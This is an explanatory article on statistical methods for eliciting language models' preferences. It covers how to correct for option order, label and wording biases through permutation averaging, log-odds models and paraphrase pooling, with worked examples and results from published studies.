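# Correcting for option order, labels and wording when measuring the values of language models

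## How a language model is asked for its preferences, and what can distort the answer

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers ask these models the kinds of questions that pollsters and psychologists ask people, such as which of two outcomes is better, whether an action is right, or how important family is in life. AI safety researchers do this because a model that carries out tasks on its own might act on the preferences it acquired in training. Social scientists do it because a model is a quick and cheap substitute for a human respondent, if its answers are good enough.

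Elicitation means getting a model to state or show a preference through a designed set of questions. The answer can depend on things unrelated to the outcomes being compared, such as which option comes first, what letter labels it and how the question is phrased. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that small changes in wording shifted choices between two names, two numbers or two invented cities by more than chance could explain. To correct for such effects, researchers collect many answers, or the probabilities behind them, and compute one number. The central question is whether that number reflects a stable value in the model or is produced by the averaging.

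### Reading a choice from next-token probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) with a vocabulary of only four words, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers.

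A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, then

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities are the ones above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, the probability that the program picks the most probable token approaches 1.

Suppose a question has only two permitted answers, "A" and "B". A researcher can directly measure the first-token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to each answer label as the next token after the question. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the researcher discards those and rescales the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to 1. If "A" has 0.60, "B" has 0.30 and everything else has 0.10, the rescaled share of "A" is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. *Representational Equality in Cross-country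 Value Simulation* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which the researcher requests the 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities and keeps only the option letters.

The alternative is to ask the question many times and count the answers. Over enough repetitions, the share of each answer approaches its probability. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) uses this relation in reverse, treating the probabilities as an estimate of what repeated queries would give. Studies often stop at ten or twenty repetitions, though, and chance has a large effect on samples that small. A model with a probability of exactly one half for "A" will still produce 14 or more "A"s in 20 tries about 6% of the time.

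Temperature affects the counts too. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 23 models that later work has both imitated and disputed, asked most questions ten times at temperature 1. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) also asked each question ten times, but at temperature 0. If a model answers without reasoning first, ten trials at temperature 0 usually all give the same answer, so the counts show which letter was most probable but not by how much.

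Counting is nevertheless often the only method available. Some companies do not release token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports this for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5. A model that reasons in writing before it answers also does not begin with a letter, so a researcher cannot infer its choice from its first token.

### The forced-choice question and its parts

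Most of this research uses forced choice, a question that offers a fixed set of options and no way to decline or call them equal. Mazeika and colleagues drew their pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. A question on their pattern might read:

> Which of these two outcomes would you prefer?
> Option A: A town library receives £1,000.
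> Option B: An animal shelter receives £1,000.
> Answer only "A" or "B".

Answers to a few thousand such pairs are enough to rank all the outcomes. Forcing the choice makes the answers easy to count but hides any hesitation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends" because a choice between only two options can impose a decision where the model has none.

The researcher wants to know whether the model prefers the library or the shelter, but the library is also listed first and labeled "A", and the question is worded in a particular way. A model has a position bias if it tends to choose an option because of where it appears in the list, and a label bias if it tends to choose an option because of its letter or number. Neither bias can be detected from a single answer, because a model that actually prefers the library would also answer "A".

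The option shown first is usually also labelled "A", so swapping the two outcomes changes both the position and the label of each. If the model answers "A" both times, researchers can't tell whether it favours the first position or the letter. Separating the two effects takes two more layouts, in which the option labelled "B" comes first, for a total of four per pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) instead gives each item a random identifier. It shows each pair in both orders and in four wordings, which makes eight conditions per pair, each sampled repeatedly.

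A researcher can test both orders of a pair of options, but only some of the countless ways to phrase a question. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used three templates in two orders, which gives six versions of every moral scenario. Blumer and colleagues began with one question, "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and had a model paraphrase it until they had fifty versions. One of the fifty asks which option the model would put first. A person might read that as a question about preference or as an instruction to sort, so the paraphrase may no longer ask the same thing.

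A question form is one combination of wording, layout and option order for a given question. The library question above is one form, and the same question with the shelter listed first is another.

### Chance, form and content

An answer can therefore change because of random sampling, the surface form of the question, or its content, meaning the outcomes it asks about. Experiments can separate these causes. If a researcher repeats a question word for word, all the variation in the answers comes from sampling. If the researcher changes the form but keeps the outcomes fixed, any shift beyond that chance variation comes from the form. Changing the outcomes while keeping the form fixed shows the effect of content, at least for that form.

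Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) designed their study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, to separate consistency from robustness. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of human beliefs, and asked each one 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms. They define consistency as the tendency to give the same answer to the same prompt, and robustness as the tendency to keep the same spread of answers when the form changes. A model could be perfectly consistent but not robust at all if it answered "A" all 25 times with the library on top and all 25 times with the shelter on top.

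A larger sample therefore does not remove bias. Asking the library question ten thousand times would give a very precise estimate of how the model answers that form of the question, and reading the first-token probability gives the same information in one step. But the model's tendency to choose the letter "A" may strongly affect both results.

### What the researcher is trying to estimate

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a procedure is meant to estimate, as distinct from the procedure and the estimate it produces. Here the estimand is the probability that the model chooses x over y, regardless of the form of the question.

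Scherrer and colleagues give this a definition in two steps. They begin with a single question form and add up the probability of every reply that amounts to choosing x. "A", "Option A" and "I would give it to the library" all count for the library, and the authors call the total the action likelihood. They then average the action likelihood over the set of question forms:

P(x over y) = Σ_z p(z) · P(x over y | form z)

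Here p(z) is the weight of form z. The result, called the marginal action likelihood, is the chance of x under a randomly drawn question form.

Under this definition, the answer depends on the weight given to each form of the question. Suppose the model picks the library with probability 0.9 when the library comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. With equal weights the answer is 0.6. If three questions in four listed the library first, it would be 0.75. Scherrer and colleagues say the analyst must choose the weights, because a natural set would require knowing how typical users phrase their questions. They weighted all their forms equally, and other choices could lead to other conclusions about the same model.

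The phrase "whatever the form of the question" is also ambiguous. It can mean an average over forms, which exists for any set of answers, or it can mean that the model gives the same answer in every form. In ordinary speech only the second would count as a stable preference, and the formula does not require it. In the example the average was 0.6, although neither order produced a figure close to that.

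### Four corrections

Permutation averaging asks the same question with the options in several orders and averages the probability given to each option's content. Dividing out a label prior means estimating how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of the option's content, then dividing the answer probabilities by that estimate. Paraphrase pooling asks the question in several wordings and combines the answers into one estimate. Reading first-token probabilities instead of sampled text removes random variation from sampling, but not the effects of option order, labels or wording.

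Survey researchers have long dealt with the same problem in people. According to the guide *Writing Survey Questions*, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center randomises the order of many answer lists, can reverse the order for some respondents when the answers form a scale, and often puts two wordings of a question to two random halves of a sample. The guide adds that randomising spreads order effects randomly over the options, so that no single answer gains, but does not eliminate them.

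Averaging over option orders is usually enough for a pollster, who wants to estimate shares of a population, because half of a population can favour the library while the other half favours the shelter. A researcher studying a language model has only one respondent. She can show it every order and see whether its answer reverses, which a pollster who shows each person one order cannot do. But if the answer does reverse, her average combines one respondent's conflicting answers.

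### The same letter twice

Suppose a model answers "A" to the library question, then answers "A" again after the researcher swaps the outcomes so that the shelter is Option A. The model has chosen each outcome once, so permutation averaging gives 50-50. This result alone doesn't show whether the model is indifferent between the two.

A model that answers "A" in both orders may have no preference between the two outcomes. The format allows no tie, so an indifferent respondent still has to pick a letter, which is how Mazeika and colleagues interpret such cases. But a strong habit of choosing "A" could also hide a preference. Suppose the probability of "A" is 0.95 when the library is Option A and 0.80 when the shelter is. At temperature 0 the model answers "A" both times, so the count is even. The underlying probabilities give the library 0.95 in one order and 0.20 in the other, an average of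 about 0.58, which is a modest lean towards the library. A model that ignored both outcomes and answered "A" to any question in this layout would also produce two "A"s.

An even average can also occur when a model has no bias toward a letter. The table gives the probability that each of three imaginary models chooses the library, under two wordings and two option orders.

| Model | Wording 1, library first | Wording 1, library second | Wording 2, library first | Wording 2, library second | Average |
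|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even in every form | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the order | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Follows the wording | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Only the model that splits its answers evenly in every form appears indifferent. The model that follows the wording gives a definite answer every time, and balancing the order alone would not expose the problem, because a researcher who used only wording 1 would report a total preference for the library. Scherrer and colleagues therefore compute two further measures, one for the model's uncertainty within a form and one for its agreement between forms. They find it hard to interpret models with low uncertainty and low agreement, which seem to hold definite beliefs that change with the phrasing.

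Averaging carries more risk when researchers use such averages to rank values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses the term "aggregation artifact" for a moral hierarchy that appears in the averaged answers but not in the separate sets of questions behind them. Chawla and colleagues suspect that one model's answers may mix several internally consistent rankings, so the average ranking might not match any of them. Ajayi and colleagues argue instead that fitting a ranking to a fixed set of answers is easy and proves little about values. They would rather test whether a model that prefers the library to the shelter still does so when the library option improves.

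## Averaging over option orders: what the arithmetic recovers and what it loses

In permutation averaging the options change places while the letters A, B, C stay in their usual order, so the researcher has to work out which option carried which letter in each version before she averages. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, write the average as

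P(option i) = (1/N) Σₖ P(the letter that option i carries in order k)

where N is the number of orders. For the library and the shelter, this means adding the probability of "A" when the library is Option A to the probability of "B" when the library is Option B, and halving the sum. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, do the same with political texts, for example when they ask a model which of two campaign advertisements is more negative. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not release probabilities, Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt and used the shares instead.

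### Which orders to use

A question with n options has n! possible orders, which is 2 for a pair, 24 for four options and 120 for five. Few researchers can afford them all, so Zheng and colleagues use cyclic permutation. The list moves round one place at a time, and whichever option stood first goes to the end. Four options w, x, y and z then need four queries:

- w, x, y, z
- x, y, z, w
- y, z, w, x
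- z, w, x, y

Across the four rotations, each option appears once in each position and once with each letter. But the rotations do not balance which options are neighbours. In three of the four lists x comes directly after w, and in none does it come directly before w. If a model judges an option partly by contrast with the one above it, averaging does not remove that influence.

The smallest design uses one order and its reversal, which takes two queries however long the list is. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how corrections change option bias in multiple-choice tests, pairs each ordering with its reversal. With two options, all three designs are the same. With four, reversal puts w in positions 1 and 4 and x in positions 2 and 3, so x never comes first. Suppose a model has no preference among the four options but gives whichever comes first four times the probability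 of any other. Then w gets 4/7 in the original order and z gets 4/7 in the reversed order, with 1/7 for each of the other options. The average is 0.36 for w and z and 0.14 for x and y, which looks like a preference for w and z. Four rotations would give each option exactly 0.25.

When the answers form a scale, such as "strongly agree", "agree", "neither", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", reversing the list is the only reordering that keeps each step next to its neighbours. Pew Research Center uses reversal for human respondents. Shuffling makes the scale confusing, so a change in the model's answer might come from the jumbled order. Rotation has the same problem, because moving the list round by one place puts "strongly agree" directly after "strongly disagree". However, reversal corrects less than rotation does. The midpoint is third in both versions, so averaging them does not remove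 a habit of choosing the third option. A habit of choosing the first option raises the averages for both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", which makes the model appear to hold stronger opinions than it does.

Even n queries are a lot when the list is long. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that reads a model's choice among as many as twenty options from its first-token probabilities. To save queries, the program starts with widely spaced rotations and stops once the leading option is far enough ahead. With one model it used an average of 10.6 of the 18 rotations, and they could show that the early answer differed from the full one on at most about 0.8% of questions. The same check failed for two of the four combinations of model and task they tried. It also measures only agreement with the full average, so if that is wrong, the shortened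 one will usually be wrong too.

A researcher with a fixed budget could instead ask each question repeatedly in one order. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review this choice in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, and cite a small advantage for varying the order. They add that when an interface returns only text, changing the order is the only practical correction, because dividing out a label prior requires the model's probabilities for the labels.

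### A preference plus a position bias

What the average recovers depends on how the bias combines with the preference, and the usual assumption concerns log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at a probability of one half, positive above it and negative below it. Log-odds L correspond to the probability

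σ(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

At temperature 1, a language model's log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B" equal the score it computes for "A" minus the score it computes for "B". So if each score is the sum of an option effect and a position effect, the log-odds are the difference between the two option effects plus the difference between the two position effects.

Let D be the strength of the preference for the library and b the advantage of being first. Then

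- library first: log-odds of the library = D + b
- library second: log-odds of the library = D − b

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this model for language models that judge other models' answers, and trace it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on the order in which people see two items. D is half the sum of the two log-odds, and b is half their difference. In the earlier example, the library's probability was 0.95 when it came first and 0.20 when it came second. The log-odds are 2.94 and −1.39, so D = 0.78 and b = 2.17. With b set to zero, the library's probability would be 0.69, whereas averaging the two probabilities gave 0.58.

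### Four ways to combine the two answers

The gap between 0.69 and 0.58 comes entirely from the choice of what to average. If D = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731, and b = 3, the library has a probability of σ(4) = 0.982 when it is first and σ(−2) = 0.119 when it is second. The table shows the results of four rules for combining these probabilities, and their results with no bias or a much larger one.

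| Rule | Calculation | b = 0 | b = 3 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Average the library's two probabilities | 0.731 | 0.551 | 0.5004 |
| Geometric mean | For each option, take the square root of the product of its two probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Product | For each option, multiply its two probabilities, then rescale | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
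| Minimum | Keep each option's lower probability, then rescale | 0.731 | 0.869 | 0.881 |

Only the geometric mean returns 0.731 whatever the bias. Rescaling the geometric means is equivalent to averaging the two log-odds, which cancels b. The product also cancels b but leaves log-odds of 2D, so it doubles the strength of every preference. The minimum rule gives the right value when there is no bias and moves towards the product's value as the bias grows.

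All four rules put the library above one half, so a researcher who only wants to know which option the model favours can use any of them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* uses the product for this, returning the option with the larger product. The differences between the rules matter when a researcher needs the number itself, for example to compare how strongly a model holds two preferences.

The result extends to longer lists. If the score of option i in position j is a content part plus a position part, then over a full set of rotations each option's scores include every position part once. The position parts therefore add the same amount to every option's average log-probability and disappear when the probabilities are rescaled. Zhang and colleagues prove this and note that it does not hold when plain probabilities are averaged. Zheng and colleagues and Licht and colleagues nevertheless average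 plain probabilities. For a different correction in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues assume that a letter's probability is a letter part multiplied by a content part. Taking logarithms turns this into the additive assumption, under which the plain mean does not recover the content part.

### Why the plain mean keeps the direction but not the strength

The plain mean exceeds one half exactly when D is positive. The proof needs two facts about σ, which are that it always rises as L rises and that σ(−L) = 1 − σ(L). The mean is above one half when

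σ(D + b) + σ(D − b) > 1

Moving the second term across gives σ(D + b) > 1 − σ(D − b), and the right-hand side equals σ(b − D). Because σ is strictly increasing, the inequality holds exactly when D + b > b − D, which means D > 0, whatever the size or sign of b.

The strength is lost because probabilities cannot go above 1. With D = 1, being first raises the library's probability from 0.731 to 0.982, a gain of 0.25. Being second lowers it to 0.119, a loss of 0.61. The bias is the same size in both orders, but the loss is larger than the gain, so the mean falls. Cai and colleagues give the exact shrinkage:

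mean − ½ = (σ(D) − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²), where t = tanh(b/2) and u = tanh(D/2)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0, so the factor is 1 when there is no bias and approaches 0 as the bias grows. For D = 1 and b = 3 it is 0.22, so the plain mean keeps about a fifth of the distance from one half. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over rotations made their models' answers much less confident, and compared this to blending the opinions of several experts. The shrinkage formula predicts that averaging would flatten the answers in the same way even if a model's preferences never changed.

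The shrinkage also depends on D, so it distorts comparisons between pairs. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for x over y and 1 for y over z, which makes them 2 for x over z. With b = 3, the plain means have log-odds of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.54, so the first two no longer sum to the third. Researchers often give each outcome a single score and explain every choice by the difference between two scores, which works only if the log-odds add up. Cai and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no set of scores fits such averaged probabilities exactly, but they note that the best fit can still be close, especially when b is small.

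### A real preference that looks like a tie

With b = 8 and D still equal to 1, the plain mean is 0.5004. If a researcher asks the question ten times in each order, about 99% of the time the model will choose the first option every time, and she will conclude that it is evenly split. Distinguishing 0.5004 from one half would take roughly 13,000 answers. At temperature 0 no number of answers is enough, since preferences of D = 0.1, 1 and 7 would all give the same tie, which Mazeika and colleagues read as indifference.

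The geometric mean still gives 0.731 here, but only if the researcher can read the probabilities accurately. The shelter's probability is only 0.0001 when the library comes first, and the library's is only 0.0009 when it comes second. If the interface reported the first of these as 0.0002, the estimate of D would fall from 1 to 0.76. Counting sampled answers doesn't help, because a count of ten to none has no finite log-odds. In practice, no formula can recover the preference when the bias is strong enough.

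### Two numbers for two questions

Calling 0.731 the true value assumes that the researcher wants to know what the model would choose without the bias. Scherrer and colleagues average over question forms, and under their definition the right number is the plain mean of 0.551, which is how often the model would pick the library if users listed the two options in random order. Cai and colleagues call these two quantities a "position-debiased latent preference" and an "order-averaged protocol probability". The plain mean describes the model's answers without assuming where they come from, while the geometric mean describes a preference behind the answers and depends on the assumption that preference and bias are additive.

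The same data give a different answer if we assume that the model sometimes ignores both outcomes and picks whichever comes first, and otherwise chooses by content. To choose the library with probability 0.982 when it is listed first and 0.119 when it is listed second, the model would have to ignore the content 86% of the time. In the remaining 14%, it would choose the library with probability 0.119/0.137, or 0.869. The minimum rule gives the same result, and it is exact under this assumption, just as the geometric mean is exact under the additive one.

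Deciding between the two accounts takes several pairs of outcomes, because both fit the data from a single pair perfectly. If the model ignored the content and chose the first option 86% of the time on every question, no option listed second could have a probability above 0.14. Under the additive model with b = 3, an option with D = 4 would still have a probability of 0.73 when listed second. Strong preferences that remain when the order is swapped therefore count against a fixed share of careless answers. Brucks and Toubia (2025, described below) cite earlier work in which order bias grew as questions became harder. The additive model predicts this if harder questions have a smaller D, although b itself might also grow.

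### Swapping the labels as well

So far b has combined position bias with label bias, and asking each pair in all four layouts separates them. If b now stands for position alone and c for the advantage of the letter "A", the four queries give:

| Library's position | Library's letter | Log-odds of the library |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | D + b + c |
| Second | B | D − b − c |
| First | B | D + b − c |
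| Second | A | D − b + c |

The average of the four is D. The average of the two rows with the library first minus the average of the other two is 2b. The average of the "A" rows minus the average of the "B" rows is 2c.

A researcher who only wants D needs just the first two queries, because those rows average to D. The other two show whether the usual layout hides a bias. If a model leans towards the first position and away from the letter "A" by the same amount, b + c is zero, and its answers do not change when the options swap places. Zheng and colleagues suspect something similar in two Llama 2 models, whose bias rose slightly in some tests after the researchers removed the letters.

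The last two rows also give a second estimate of D. If it differs from the first, the preference itself depends on the layout. An alternative to swapping letters is to attach a random identifier to each item, as Chawla and colleagues do. This spreads each label's effect across many questions, so it averages out over the study but not within a single pair.

### When the bias depends on the content

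Any two log-odds can be written as D + b and D − b, so the additive model fits every pair of answers perfectly, and the fit is no evidence for it. The additive model can also give the wrong preference, and a single pair of answers cannot reveal the error. Suppose a language model has no preference between the library and the shelter, but the library gains 2 in log-odds from coming first while the shelter gains nothing, perhaps because the library's description is longer or more vivid. The library's log-odds are then 2 when it is first and 0 when it is second, and averaging gives D = 1. A language model with a real preference of 1 and an ordinary position bias of 1 would produce the same numbers. Under all four combination rules, the first language model would appear to prefer the library.

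A position bias that varies from pair to pair is harmless as long as both options in a pair gain equally from coming first. If the gains differ, half the difference ends up in D. Cai and colleagues discuss proofs by Jian Xu and co-authors that a bias tied to an item's quality cannot be separated from that quality without extra kinds of comparison. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem in their own model by assuming that each judge has the same b for all pairs. Under that assumption, the researcher doesn't need to ask about each pair in both orders. She could ask about x and y with x first, y and z with y first, and z and x with z first. When she adds the three log-odds of choosing the first option, the preferences cancel, leaving 3b.

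Zhang and colleagues tested the additive assumption by measuring the flip rate, or how often reversing the options changed the model's answer, after averaging over rotations. With two options it fell from 18% to zero, but this was guaranteed because a list of two and its reverse have the same rotations, so their averages are identical whatever the model does. Twenty options give a real test, since the rotations of the reversed list are different prompts from those of the original. Reversal still changed the answer on 14% of questions in a task about bank enquiries and 18% in a task about newsgroup posts, whereas it would have changed none if the effects of position and content simply added up.

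Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options by their text before rotating them, so that any listing of the same options produces the same prompts. The flip rate would then be zero by construction. But sorting would also lock in one arbitrary arrangement of neighbouring options, and any influence neighbours have on the answer would remain.

### Thirty-two versions of one question

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied order and labels together with three other features of the question. They showed GPT-4 three sets of five items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. Each question came in 32 versions, covering every combination of five two-way choices:

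- letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) as labels
- the last two labels in their usual order or swapped
- the last two sets in one order or the other
- "closer" or "farther" in the question
- an answer with an explanation or without one

With six categories and 30 questions in each, this made 5,760 prompts, and GPT-4 failed to answer 313 of them. The researchers had filled the sets at random, so neither of the last two should be closer on average. An unbiased model would choose the first-listed option half the time and "B" half the time. GPT-4 chose the first-listed option 63% of the time and, when the labels were letters, preferred "B" to "C" 74% of the time.

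The biases also changed with the rest of the prompt. Replacing letters with symbols nearly removed the label bias, with "%" chosen over "*" only 54% of the time, but the share of first-listed choices rose from 54% to 73%. The first-listed option was chosen 70% of the time when the prompt asked which set was closer and 56% when it asked which was farther. Asking for an explanation reduced both biases but removed neither. The most biased prompt used letters in their usual order and the word "closer", which Brucks and Toubia describe as the likely default for many users. On that prompt GPT-4 chose "B", which was also listed first, 91.67% of the time. Llama 3.1 reached 99.44% with symbols in place of letters. If b and c depend this much on a single word, a researcher can't assume that estimates from one prompt apply to another.

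Telling the model that the order was random did not remove the bias. In a second experiment, which used single words instead of sets, Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 that they had randomised the order and labels. It still chose the first-listed option 63.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% when they told it they had chosen the order themselves. Both statements made Llama 3.1 favour the second option instead.

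When Brucks and Toubia pooled the answers to all 32 versions and took the majority for each question, the bias disappeared. Of the two arbitrary sets, GPT-4 then chose the one numbered 2 in 50.01% of cases, and Llama 3.1 in 50.06%. But this test has the same weakness as the two-option flip rate, because a model that always answered "B" would also split evenly across a fully balanced design. An even split shows that the design is balanced, but it is little evidence that the individual answers are right. Brucks and Toubia similarly note that a coin flip is unbiased but inaccurate. They therefore ran a further check with single words. Their rough answer key was an older program that measures how similar two words are, and against it pooling made GPT-4 more accurate as well as less biased. No such key exists for the choice between the library and the shelter. For researchers who cannot run every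 version, they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels, which takes four prompts per question.

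## Pooling answers across paraphrases: the statistics and the choice of wordings

Asking a question with its two options in both orders cancels a position bias, because each option comes first once. Wording bias can't be cancelled this way, because a phrasing of the library question that nudges a model towards the library has no opposite that nudges it back by the same amount. A researcher can only average over several wordings, and the result depends on how many she uses and which ones.

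Pooling answers across paraphrases estimates the marginal action likelihood, which is the probability of an action averaged over question forms z with weights p(z). Two equally weighted forms with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3 average to 0.6, and so do two forms that are both at 0.6. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish such cases by measuring uncertainty within each form and agreement between forms.

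### Indecision within a form and disagreement between forms

Both measures build on entropy, which describes how unpredictable a choice is. If a model picks x with probability p and y otherwise, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a model's answers, in bits, is 0 when the model always makes the same choice, about 0.72 for an 80–20 split, and 1 for a 50–50 split. Scherrer and colleagues calculate the entropy of the answers to each form separately, then take the average, E.

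The other measure, question-form consistency, compares each form with the pooled answer p̄. For a form in which x has probability p_z, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(p_z ‖ p̄) = p_z log₂ (p_z / p̄) + (1 − p_z) log₂ ((1 − p_z) / (1 − p̄))

This is 0 when the form agrees with the pooled answer and grows as the two move apart. Consistency, C, is one minus the average divergence over the forms. With equal weights, the three quantities are related by

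H(p̄) = E + (1 − C)

The proof starts from the entropy of the pooled answer, which is the average over forms of −p_z log₂ p̄ − (1 − p_z) log₂ (1 − p̄), because p̄ is the average of the p_z. Writing log₂ p̄ as log₂ p_z − log₂ (p_z / p̄), and log₂ (1 − p̄) in the same way, splits each term into that form's entropy plus its divergence from p̄. The entropies average to E and the divergences to 1 − C.

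For the library at 0.9 and 0.3, E is 0.675 and 1 − C is 0.296, which add up to 0.971, the entropy of a 60–40 split. The table applies the same formula to three imaginary models whose pooled answers all split 50–50.

| Model | x in half the forms | x in the other half | E | C | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided in every form | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leans one way or the other | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
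| Certain, but reverses with the form | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The uncertainty comes entirely from within the forms in the top row and entirely from disagreement between forms in the bottom row.

High consistency does not show that a model has a preference, since a model that tosses a coin in every form gets the highest possible score. The cut-off is also lenient. Scherrer and colleagues count a model as consistent above 0.6, and a model that gave x a probability of 0.85 in half the forms and 0.15 in the rest would pass with 0.61. Small samples distort both measures. With five answers per form, a coin-tossing model will often split 4 to 1 in one form and 2 to 3 in the next. Over six forms, its measured E would average 0.83 and its measured C about 0.86, although both should be 1.

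### The survey of 28 models

Scherrer and colleagues ran their MoralChoice survey in May and June 2023, so its results are dated. It covered 28 models from seven companies, ranging from one with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. In 687 clear scenarios, human annotators agreed that one action was better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian rather than hitting them. Another 680 scenarios were ambiguous, such as one about whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

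The model had to answer with a letter in one template, repeat its chosen option word for word in another, and say yes or no in the third when asked whether it preferred one action over the other. For each of the six forms, the researchers drew five answers per clear scenario and ten per ambiguous one, for a total of about 61,000 answers from each model.

Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were undecided in the ambiguous ones. Six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain even in the clear ones. The two measures divided these six into two groups, both with high pooled entropy. Three OpenAI models were certain within a form, but their answers changed with the option order and the template. Two BigScience models and one from Google gave similar answers across forms but were uncertain in all of them.

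Seven models, most of them large, had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average pooled entropy of 0.7. The pooled answers of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster of mostly open models. A wording effect that was the same in every scenario could not produce this agreement, because shifting all of a model's answers by the same amount doesn't change the correlations. The averages therefore reflect something about the content of the scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the four models similar leanings.

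The researchers told the models not to refuse and discarded unusable answers. When a form produced no usable answer at all, they set its probability to 0.5. A model that refused a question in every form would therefore get the same scores as one that answered at random.

### Choosing the weights means choosing part of the answer

The pooled probability always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities from the individual forms, and its exact value depends on the weights. Suppose the model chooses the library with probability 0.9 when it answers with a letter, 0.9 when it repeats the option, and 0.2 when it answers yes or no. A researcher who weights these three forms equally gets a pooled probability of 0.67. One who drops the yes-or-no form gets 0.9, and one who adds four more yes-or-no wordings with the same result gets 0.4. All three weight their forms equally, but the first two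 conclude that the model prefers the library and the third concludes that it doesn't.

Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, because the researcher has already chosen which forms to include. The lowest and highest values are worth publishing next to the average. If the library's value is above one half in every form, no weighted average can reverse the preference. If some forms fall above one half and others below, the direction of the result depends on the weights the researcher chooses.

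Researchers can also deliberately choose a model and prompt to suit a conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-analysis of studies that used language models to label text, in which such choices could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

Messing studies the error that arises when researchers use language models to grade or label text, or test the models on benchmarks. He proposes pooling only wordings that share the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. By that rule, the three MoralChoice templates use three different answer formats, so a researcher should compare their results before averaging them.

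The rule can greatly change the result. Messing asked models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, using five versions of the prompt. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its replies were cut off. Without that version, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. It would have accounted for 70% if he had kept that version and marked the cut-off replies wrong.

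### Writing paraphrases and checking their meaning

The MoralChoice templates were handwritten, which limits how many a study can have. Back-translation generates paraphrases automatically. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, used it to test factual knowledge in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in sentences. They translated each prompt into German in seven ways, then translated each of those back into English in seven ways. Of the 49 results, they kept the ones that the round trip was most likely to produce. For example, "x shares a border with y" might become "x adjoins y". This ranking favours faithful translations, but it doesn't test whether the meaning stayed the same.

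A paraphrase that looks close to the original can still produce very different answers. For questions about the position an athlete plays, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23.2 points. Prompts that differed more in spelling tended to differ more in which facts they retrieved, but the correlation was only 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues could check answers about facts, so they could find out which wordings worked. They chose the weights p(z) by accuracy on a separate set of facts. A weighted mixture of handwritten prompts and prompts mined from Wikipedia raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. They could also assume that wording errors mostly make a model seem to know less than it does, because a model can fail a clumsy prompt about a fact it knows. They therefore treat the accuracy of any single prompt as a lower bound on what the model knows.

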